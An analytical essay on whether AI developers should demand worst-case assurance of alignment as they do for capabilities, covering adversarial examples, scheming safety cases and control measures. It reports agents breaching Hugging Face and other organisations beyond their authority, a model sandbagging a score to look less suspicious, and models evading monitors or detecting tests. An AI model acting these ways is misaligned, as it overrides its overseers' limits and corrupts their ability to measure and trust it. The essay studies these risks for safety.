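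These results are encouraging about typical behaviour. Someone who wants worst-case assurance will notice the "nearly" and the remaining 5%.

Garriga-Alonso doesn't think the remainder has to be zero, because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". When a bridge falls, engineers build the next one differently. He expects no single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since models are expensive to build and improve fairly smoothly. An aligned model can also help align a slightly more capable successor. Yann LeCun had earlier made a similar argument, saying that a developer would have to be "rather incompetent" to have no way of adding new terms to an AI's objective after it misbehaved.

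But some failures may leave nobody able to correct them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agrees that one new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world by itself. He worries more about a misaligned model that helps to design its successor. It could secretly align the successor with itself, and a more capable system could then carry out the takeover. Hubinger also warns that developers might learn to detect misalignment without learning how to remove it. Training a model until the detector stops flagging it may only teach it to fool the detector.

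They also disagree about how far apart successive models will be. Hubinger thinks progress is exponential, so the gap between each model and the one supervising it will keep growing. Another participant objected that this depends on the unit. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but scores based on how often one model beats another have risen closer to a straight line. Hubinger conceded that measurement was tricky. Nobody has a unit for how hard it is to supervise a smarter system, so neither measure can settle the question.

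Even so, Hubinger considers current models quite well aligned and thinks it plausible that the optimists' plan will work. His colleague Jan Leike told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet.

Learning from failures also requires noticing them. A Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal describes developers who repeatedly correct AI agents that have drifted out of alignment. Developers correct only the faults they detect, so agents with undetectable faults accumulate. Suppose 1% of the aligned agents drift in each round and the developer catches 90% of those. After 50 rounds, about 5% of all the agents would be misaligned without anyone knowing, even though the detector caught the same share of drifting agents each round. Better detectors would slow this accumulation, and it matters less if developers often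 replace the agents with fresh ones.

### A decade of work on adversarial examples

A developer who accepted the demand would try to make a model behave well on every input. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how a much simpler version of that project went.

About ten years before the talk, researchers discovered that they could make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In Carlini's example, a model labels a photograph of a cat correctly with 88% confidence, then labels the altered version as guacamole with 99% confidence. An attacker finds the change with the same gradient calculation that developers use in training, but adjusts the image instead of the network.

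This should make defences easy to test, yet researchers kept publishing ones that failed. One defence, presented at a leading security conference, had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. When Carlini ran the authors' own attack, accuracy went up, though an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defences improved steadily for a while, then progress stalled for about four years. Carlini says that more than nine thousand papers in ten years had produced very limited progress on this one problem.

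Carlini thinks that language models are mostly a harder case than image classifiers. A classifier either labels an image correctly or doesn't, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer gives someone useful instructions for a bomb. Text offers an attacker fewer possibilities than an image with a million adjustable values, so defences may turn out to be easier to build, but Carlini worries that nobody would know whether they worked. He can test an image defence in two days and doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model.

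*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in safety training, where developers patch a particular attack but leave models vulnerable to many similar ones.

Robustness can also make a model less useful. Training a classifier to resist altered images often makes it less accurate on normal ones. Language models face a related trade-off, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra might get in the way of legitimate work.

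Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose a problem that does not require them to solve adversarial examples first. Optimists can reasonably take this as a warning against requiring worst-case assurance at all, since a condition that no model can meet amounts to a ban on releasing any. Supporters of the standard can answer that a system doesn't become safe because proving it safe is too hard. In Arbital's example, someone asks a security professional for an operating system that nobody could hack for a century, with the fate of the world depending on it. The professional should advise against making the world's fate depend on any such system.

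The precedent is also more about attackers than about misalignment. Carlini points out that if a determined adversary can't make a model do something, the model won't do it by chance either. But someone who tricks a model into misbehaving hasn't shown that it would ever have done so on its own. The record of broken defences therefore gives little reason to think that models have bad aims, though it does give good reason to doubt any developer who claims to have ruled out bad behaviour on every input.

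### What developers ask for in 2026

Developers release models on much less evidence than this. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic relies on behavioural tests and a judgement of the remaining risk. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra.

Such evidence can still stop a release. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A month earlier, OpenAI had been less strict with GPT-6 Astra, releasing it with safeguards despite rating it Critical in cybersecurity.

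OpenAI did not need worst-case reasoning to reach this decision, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that someone had thought to run. An optimist can say that ordinary testing worked, and a pessimist can reply that it worked because the model did not hide the problem. If the model had passed, they would again have disagreed about how much evidence of alignment a pass provides.

In September, OpenAI also called for developers to prepare safety cases before frontier training runs. The finished model doesn't exist yet at that point, so the developer would have to argue from earlier models, the planned training and the controls around it. This is closer to a security mindset than testing a model afterwards, because the developer has to state its assumptions while it can still change the plan. But a safety case only has to show that a catastrophe is unlikely, so it can leave out many of the models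 that training might produce.

### Two readings of the summer's incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious of several cases in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their authority. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluation joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents went back to April.

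To an optimist like Garriga-Alonso, developers can survive and learn from failures like these. The agents were trying to get a good result on their immediate task, and investigators could work out why they acted as they did. Both companies published accounts of the incidents and paused some of their work. OpenAI also built a test for similar behaviour, which Astra passed.

A pessimist will recognise the dialogue's point about optimisation. Nobody designed the agents to be hostile, but a strong search for a better score led them to act in ways their developers had not planned for. So many agents took part that treating each one as a separate small risk would have been badly wrong. OpenAI also did not catch them during the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July.

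The incidents weaken Garriga-Alonso's claim that further training simply makes models better at following their developers' intentions. They are much weaker evidence that any model has a hidden long-term aim, since pursuing a higher score explains what the agents did at Hugging Face. His claim that people can recover from alignment failures has held up so far, but it has been tested only on failures that somebody noticed.

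## Whether the differences justify two standards

Someone who assumes the worst when testing capabilities, but accepts ordinary evidence about alignment, can seem inconsistent. Written out, the charge is:

1. A developer should judge a release by the worst that a plausible adversary could bring about.
2. A misaligned model would be such an adversary.
3. The developer can't rule out that its model is misaligned.
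4. So the model's alignment must pass a worst-case test too.

### Which premise each side denies

Pessimists accept all three premises. Optimists can accept that a misaligned model would be an adversary, as Pope does, and that nobody can completely rule out misalignment.

Optimists reject an unstated assumption the argument depends on, that every adversary nobody can rule out is plausible enough to plan for. The opening premise is about plausible adversaries, but being unable to rule out an adversary shows only that one is possible. A developer can't rule out that one of the world's best virologists will use its chatbot to start a pandemic, yet it doesn't design every test around that person. Optimists are right to reject the assumption, because it would let anyone block a release by describing a disaster that nobody can disprove.

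Pessimists can argue that an adversarial model is plausible, which is a better premise than that nobody can rule one out. Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) calls deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to get through training and testing, "actually quite likely".

Narayanan and Kapoor instead object to the opening premise, because they don't accept offensive capability alone as a measure of risk. Their objection covers both kinds of test, so the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to them.

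### A weaker conclusion

Even if misalignment is plausible, the conclusion requires too much. Testers who worry about malicious users assume the malice and measure how much harm it could do, rather than making the developer prove that every user is well-meaning. Treating the model the same way would mean assuming it is misaligned and measuring how much harm it could do despite the developer's safeguards.

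Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show how a developer could argue this. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and split the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

A developer can argue that the model is unable to scheme, that it couldn't do serious damage if it did, or that control measures such as monitoring and restricted permissions would stop it. None of these arguments requires showing that the model is aligned. Balesni and colleagues considered the science of alignment "too nascent" to be the main basis for a safety case, so they used alignment arguments only as support.

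Consistency therefore requires a release to be safe even if the model is misaligned. A developer can meet that requirement by showing that the model is unable to cause harm or that controls would prevent it from doing so, and needs assurance of alignment only if both arguments fail. An optimist can be accused of inconsistency for refusing to test safeguards against a misaligned model, but not merely for refusing to demand proof of alignment.

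Most optimists still want to treat the two risks differently, and they have five main reasons.

### Malicious people certainly exist

Developers know that some people want to commit mass murder, and have records of what past attackers spent. A popular model is almost certain to have some of these people as users. If one user in a million would misuse a model, the chance of at least one such person among 10 million users is above 99.99%. Severe misalignment doesn't become more likely in this way as more people use the model, because if training gave the model good aims, no copy will have a secret plan, even across a billion conversations.

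A developer doesn't need to be certain of a danger to test for it. Developers began testing whether models could help people make biological weapons without waiting for an AI-assisted attack. And disagreement about misalignment isn't evidence that it's unlikely.

Milder misalignment also does exist. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and only in August, while collecting material for METR, did the company discover a fourth break-in, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A lack of known cases is only modest reassurance when a developer can overlook a break-in for about seven months.

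The known failures are still quite different from a hidden plan. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task. Monitors found dishonesty about such steps, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its responses, or 2,000 per billion. Anthropic found no sign that these cases served a hidden goal.

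The difference in certainty justifies starting with a higher probability for malicious users than for severely misaligned models, but it doesn't justify leaving misaligned models out of the tests. One clear case of a model pursuing a hidden long-term aim would also greatly weaken the argument for two standards.

### One success and any number of good acts

One working exploit is enough to show that a model can write one, but even a thousand instances of good behavior leave open whether a model has good motives or is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Holden Karnofsky develops this contrast in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He wishes AI safety research were like car safety research, in which a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real one.

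His example of what can go wrong is Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators uncovered a sophisticated doping programme. If a developer changes its training and then catches its models in fewer deceptions, the models may have become more honest. They may also have become better at deceiving, or at judging when someone would catch them.

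Karnofsky also compares developers to King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom. A tester can observe how a model behaves while people are in charge, but can't safely give it a real chance to take over. It was easier to catch Volkswagen, whose cars reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. Karnofsky guesses that regulators did so by testing the cars on the road and figuring out how the cheating software worked.

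The contrast is a flawed defence of two standards, though, because it compares proving that a capability is present with proving that misalignment is absent. One success proves that a model has a capability, and one sufficiently bad act can prove that it is misaligned. But to approve a release, the developer needs to show that the model can't do the harm or that it won't. However many tests the developer runs, failed attempts don't prove inability and good acts don't prove good motives.

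The evidence from the two kinds of test can still differ in strength. As an invented example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that a thorough test would miss the skill 10% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the skill drops to about 9%. Now suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned but careful, that such a model would pass the alignment test 99% of the time, and that an aligned model would always pass. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is still about 4.95%, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the test.

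The 99% is pessimistic for current models, but they often suspect tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading the model's internal activity suggested that Mythos Preview suspected a test, without writing this down, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on monitored use by its own staff, which isn't a test that the model could recognise. This is good evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary work, but it can't show what the model would do with an opportunity that never arose.

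Good behaviour is often weaker evidence that a model is aligned than failure on a thorough capability test is that it lacks the capability. This difference is a reason to trust a passed alignment test less, and it doesn't justify optimists in asking for less evidence.

### Hiding a skill and feigning good conduct

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger argues that evidence about a model's capabilities can be stronger than evidence about its alignment, because a deceptive model would find it hard to hide a skill while developers fine-tune it on that skill, but easy to look aligned. A commenter explained that training penalises a model for acting incapable but not for acting aligned.

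In a later post, Hubinger gives an example. The developer writes multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, splits them randomly into two sets, trains the model on one set and tests it on the other. Because the split is random, the model can't tell from the questions which set it is facing. Hubinger expects the result to be reliable until models are far more capable than people, unless the models can interfere with their own training.

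Training a model to show a behavior before testing for it can reveal a dangerous capability, but it can't measure alignment. If a developer trained a model not to resist shutdown and then tested whether it resists, the test would show that the model can behave as trained, but the developer wanted to know what it would have done without that training.

Testing without training doesn't solve the problem, because a model can wait to misbehave until it sees something that testers can't fake. In an example that Hubinger credits to Paul Christiano, the model waits for the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has been able to factorise it. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers couldn't produce them.

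Hubinger's alternative is an understanding-based evaluation, in which the developer has to show that it understands what kind of model training produced and why. He would make the requirement stricter as models become more capable. He thinks preventing deception may be easier than detecting it, because a deceptive model would resist detection, but nothing necessarily resists the developer before such a model exists. This is close to Pope's view that training isn't an adversary, though Hubinger is much more worried about the outcome.

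Nobody yet knows how a developer could prove its understanding. Hubinger's post and its comments consider several methods:

- **Causal scrubbing** tests an explanation of which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Hubinger thinks a useless explanation could pass by claiming that the whole model matters for everything.
- **Auditing games** ask researchers to tell different models apart with their tools. They measure how good the tools are, which isn't the same as how well anyone understands a particular model.
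- **Prediction** asks the developer to forecast behaviour in new situations. A developer could do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one.
- **Removing data** asks the developer to correct a fault only by taking examples out of the training set. Hubinger thinks success would be real evidence of understanding, but that retraining a large model this way would cost too much.

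He also suggests that, if progress is slow enough, developers could be required to explain every past failure. That would be a demanding test, but it would come too late for a failure that nobody could recover from.

Fine-tuning has a smaller advantage on long tasks, where an agent keeps responding to its own earlier output. Balesni and colleagues think a strict match between training and test may be impossible for such tasks. Many important capability tests now use them.

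Even so, this is the best reason to trust a capability score more than an alignment score. Experiments support it, since fine-tuning usually recovered hidden skills. But it is a reason to use a different kind of test for alignment, and Hubinger wants that test to cover the worst case too.

### What a failed test costs

When a closed model fails a capability test, the developer can usually release it with safeguards. Failing an alignment test may restrict the developer far more. In a simplified scheme that Hubinger uses as an illustration, a developer first asks whether its next model could cause a catastrophe. If it could, the developer trains no larger models unless it is confident that the model wouldn't try.

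This difference can justify two policies even for someone with a single attitude to risk. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, C the cost of a precaution, and p the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe. The precaution prevents an expected loss of pL, so it is worth taking if:

pL > C, or p > C/L

With hypothetical numbers, and L set at 10,000, the thresholds are:

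| Precaution | Cost, C | Smallest reduction in probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards after a failed capability test | 1 | 0.01% |
| Withhold the model until its alignment is assured | 100 | 1% |

Suppose adding safeguards and withholding the model would each lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each would prevent an expected loss of 10, which is more than the safeguards cost but much less than withholding the model costs. A developer who cares equally about both dangers should therefore add the safeguards and release the model.

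This explanation fits what optimists say about other cases. If their objection depends on the consequences of failing a test, they should resist capability tests when those consequences are severe and accept alignment tests when they are minor. Narayanan and Kapoor do both. They oppose bans on open weights, where a failed test could end the release, but support tests for deception.

Developers' formal commitments also fit this pattern. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk from misaligned models partly as practice for possible future obligations. Until then, Anthropic's policy had taken effect mainly for misuse by people, for which the company already had safeguards.

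However, the result depends on the size of the loss. If a misaligned model could cause a loss of 1,000,000, withholding it would be worthwhile even if this reduced the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the same threshold as for the cheap safeguards. People who expect misaligned AI to end human civilisation can therefore reach the opposite policy from the same formula.

The cost also varies. A developer with doubts about alignment can limit the model's permissions, monitor it or offer it to fewer customers. If such measures cost 5, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would justify them. OpenAI chose this kind of response for GPT-6 Astra, but developers sometimes bear the full cost, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

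A precaution should be judged by the risk it removes, which can be much smaller than the total risk. If withholding one model removed a tenth of the 1% extinction risk that Pope and Belrose estimate, it would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The reduction would be smaller if competitors released similar models anyway.

Of the five reasons, cost best explains people's positions. It can also justify those positions, but only if people say how likely they think the catastrophe is and how bad it would be. An optimist who rejects worst-case assurance because of its cost doesn't have that reason to reject cheap tests of whether safeguards would contain a misaligned model.

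### Whether anyone can carry out the test

Capability testing is difficult, but published protocols describe how to do it, and a developer can hire people to do the work. No accepted procedure exists for worst-case assurance of alignment. In his post, Hubinger names a key assumption for every other kind of evaluation, but for understanding-based evaluations he writes "???". It seems unreasonable to make release depend on a test that nobody knows how to run.

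Yet the lack of a test doesn't make a model safer. If engineers couldn't inspect a bridge, the city wouldn't treat it as having passed inspection. The city might keep lorries off the bridge or close it, depending on how much people needed to cross and how bad a collapse would be.

Procedures that fall short of worst-case assurance can also be useful. The 2025 pilot report by Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk from misaligned action by Anthropic's deployed models was very low but "not fully negligible", and METR reviewed the report independently. METR (2026) later reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Outsiders can therefore examine a developer's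 case for alignment and find specific faults in it, even though nobody can certify the model for every situation.

Capability tests are becoming harder to use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, which were too easy to show the limits of what it could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether the model could easily replace entry-level researchers. Such a survey is useful evidence, but it falls far short of measuring the most that a skilled attacker could get out of a model.

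The lack of a procedure is a good reason not to require worst-case assurance in a release rule today. It does not justify skipping the assessments that developers can already do, and it is not evidence either way about whether a model is safe to release in the meantime.

### How a capability score depends on motives

In practice, a developer can't fully answer either the capability question or the alignment question without assuming something about the other, although both sides have so far treated the two as separate, with separate evidence.

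A low capability score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Anthropic reports that in one transcript from a test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly high scores and deliberately chose one with a lower score to look less suspicious. This was a single case, but the model's effort to influence what testers thought affected its recorded score.

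Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging. The developer can show that the model can't sandbag, monitor it for signs that it intends to, or prevent it from doing so, for instance by fine-tuning. They add that the developer can't use the first argument when testing the skills that sandbagging requires. A low score on a test of secrecy may mean that the model is bad at keeping secrets, or that it is good enough to hide the skill.

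### How an alignment finding depends on inability

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, which would influence most of what the model does. The company considered three explanations. The model might have no unknown dangerous tendencies, it might have some and have hidden them, or the assessment might not have brought them out.

To argue that the model hadn't hidden anything, Anthropic relied on evidence that it lacked the skill. Three kinds of test were especially relevant:

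- In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, whereas earlier models almost never did.
- In another test, an automated investigator tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation. No recent Claude model could reliably keep the secret.
- A third test asked models to take a harmless action at a specified low rate, as a model might if it wanted to misbehave too rarely for anyone to notice. Mythos Preview couldn't do this under realistic conditions.

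These results made Anthropic moderately confident that a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview would have revealed its misalignment. Anthropic had used this reasoning before. One of the main claims in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment. The full pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) had given strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time while avoiding detection.

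The alignment finding rests partly on low capability scores, and relying on those scores means assuming that the model didn't underperform on purpose, or "sandbag". The usual remedy, fine-tuning on the tested skill, is difficult here. Anthropic says that training a model directly to evade a monitor could make it unrealistically good at evasion. It did no such training and acknowledges that it can't rule out sandbagging.

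Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely, partly because scores on the secret side tasks rose plausibly from one model to the next. To fake this, a model would have had to do better than its predecessors, but not suspiciously so, and Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could do that without revealing it in its written reasoning. This argument again relies on the model being poor at concealment. On the password and low-rate tests, however, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6, which surprised Anthropic.

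The argument isn't completely circular. Anthropic searched for prompts that would improve the model's performance on SHADE-Arena, and also tested a version trained to refuse less. Neither made the model significantly better at hiding. Researchers read many transcripts, and staff had used the model for real work. Older and weaker models, which were even less able to hide misaligned aims, had shown no sign of having them. This outside evidence makes the conclusion reasonable. It is weaker when a new model is much more capable than the last one, which is why Anthropic gave less weight to the record of older models.

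Optimists about alignment rely on capability evidence more than they may realise. When they point out that nobody has caught a model with a secret plan, they assume that such a model would probably have been caught. That assumption depends on how well models can hide their plans, and a test has to measure that ability.

### When inability arguments lapse

In 2023 Hubinger wrote that developers didn't need good alignment evaluations yet, because models mostly couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried. By April 2026 Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview might be capable of every task in the six routes to harm the company studied, given enough computation, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Because Anthropic could no longer argue that the model lacked the basic skills, it argued that the model was unlikely to try and couldn't reliably succeed in secret at the first attempt.

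The formula from Balesni and colleagues shows how much more the alignment evidence then has to do. The numbers here are invented:

| | Can scheme | Will scheme, if it can | Harm, if it schemes | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Strong model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Strong model, original total risk | 90% | 0.0022% | 50% | 0.001% |

The strong model is no more likely to scheme than the weak one, but its total risk is 4,500 times as high. To reduce the risk to the weak model's level through alignment alone, the developer would need to show that the chance of scheming is about 1 in 45,000 instead of 1 in 10. An ordinary behavioural assessment can't establish a probability that low, especially if the model is good at recognising tests.

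Anthropic described the same effect without numbers. It judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. It concluded that precautions have to improve faster as capabilities grow, even if models' tendencies stay the same.

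According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's next assessment, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in that rating, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. The alignment part of the assessment still depended on the claim that models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

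Control measures can replace some of the lost assurance, since a developer can test them while assuming the model is misaligned. But this argument also works only up to some level of model capability. Balesni and colleagues require the red team to be better at defeating the controls than the model is. They also say nobody could currently show that monitoring for sandbagging works on a model that can plan its scheming entirely in its internal activity, because the monitor would have nothing to read.

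A developer can defend two standards most easily while its models are weak, because a capability test can then show that a model is unable to do serious harm or to hide its intentions. Once a model can do both, its capability score no longer supports releasing it, and its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is aligned. An optimist can still argue that training rarely produces a model with bad aims, but that argument needs evidence about training or about the model's internals. Hubinger wanted an understanding-based evaluation to provide such evidence.
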